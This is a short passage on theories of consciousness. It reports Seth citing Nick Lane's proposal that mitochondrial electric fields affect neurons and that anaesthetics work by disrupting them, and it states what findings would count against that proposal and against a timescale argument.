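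Seth cites a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane in which energy metabolism has a more direct role. Lane suggests that mitochondria create electric fields strong enough to influence neurons, and that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disrupting the processes that generate these fields. An anaesthetic that worked without affecting those processes would count against his proposal. The timescale argument would be wrong if interrupting a slow process such as scaling changed an experience within a second, before the strength of any synapse had measurably changed.
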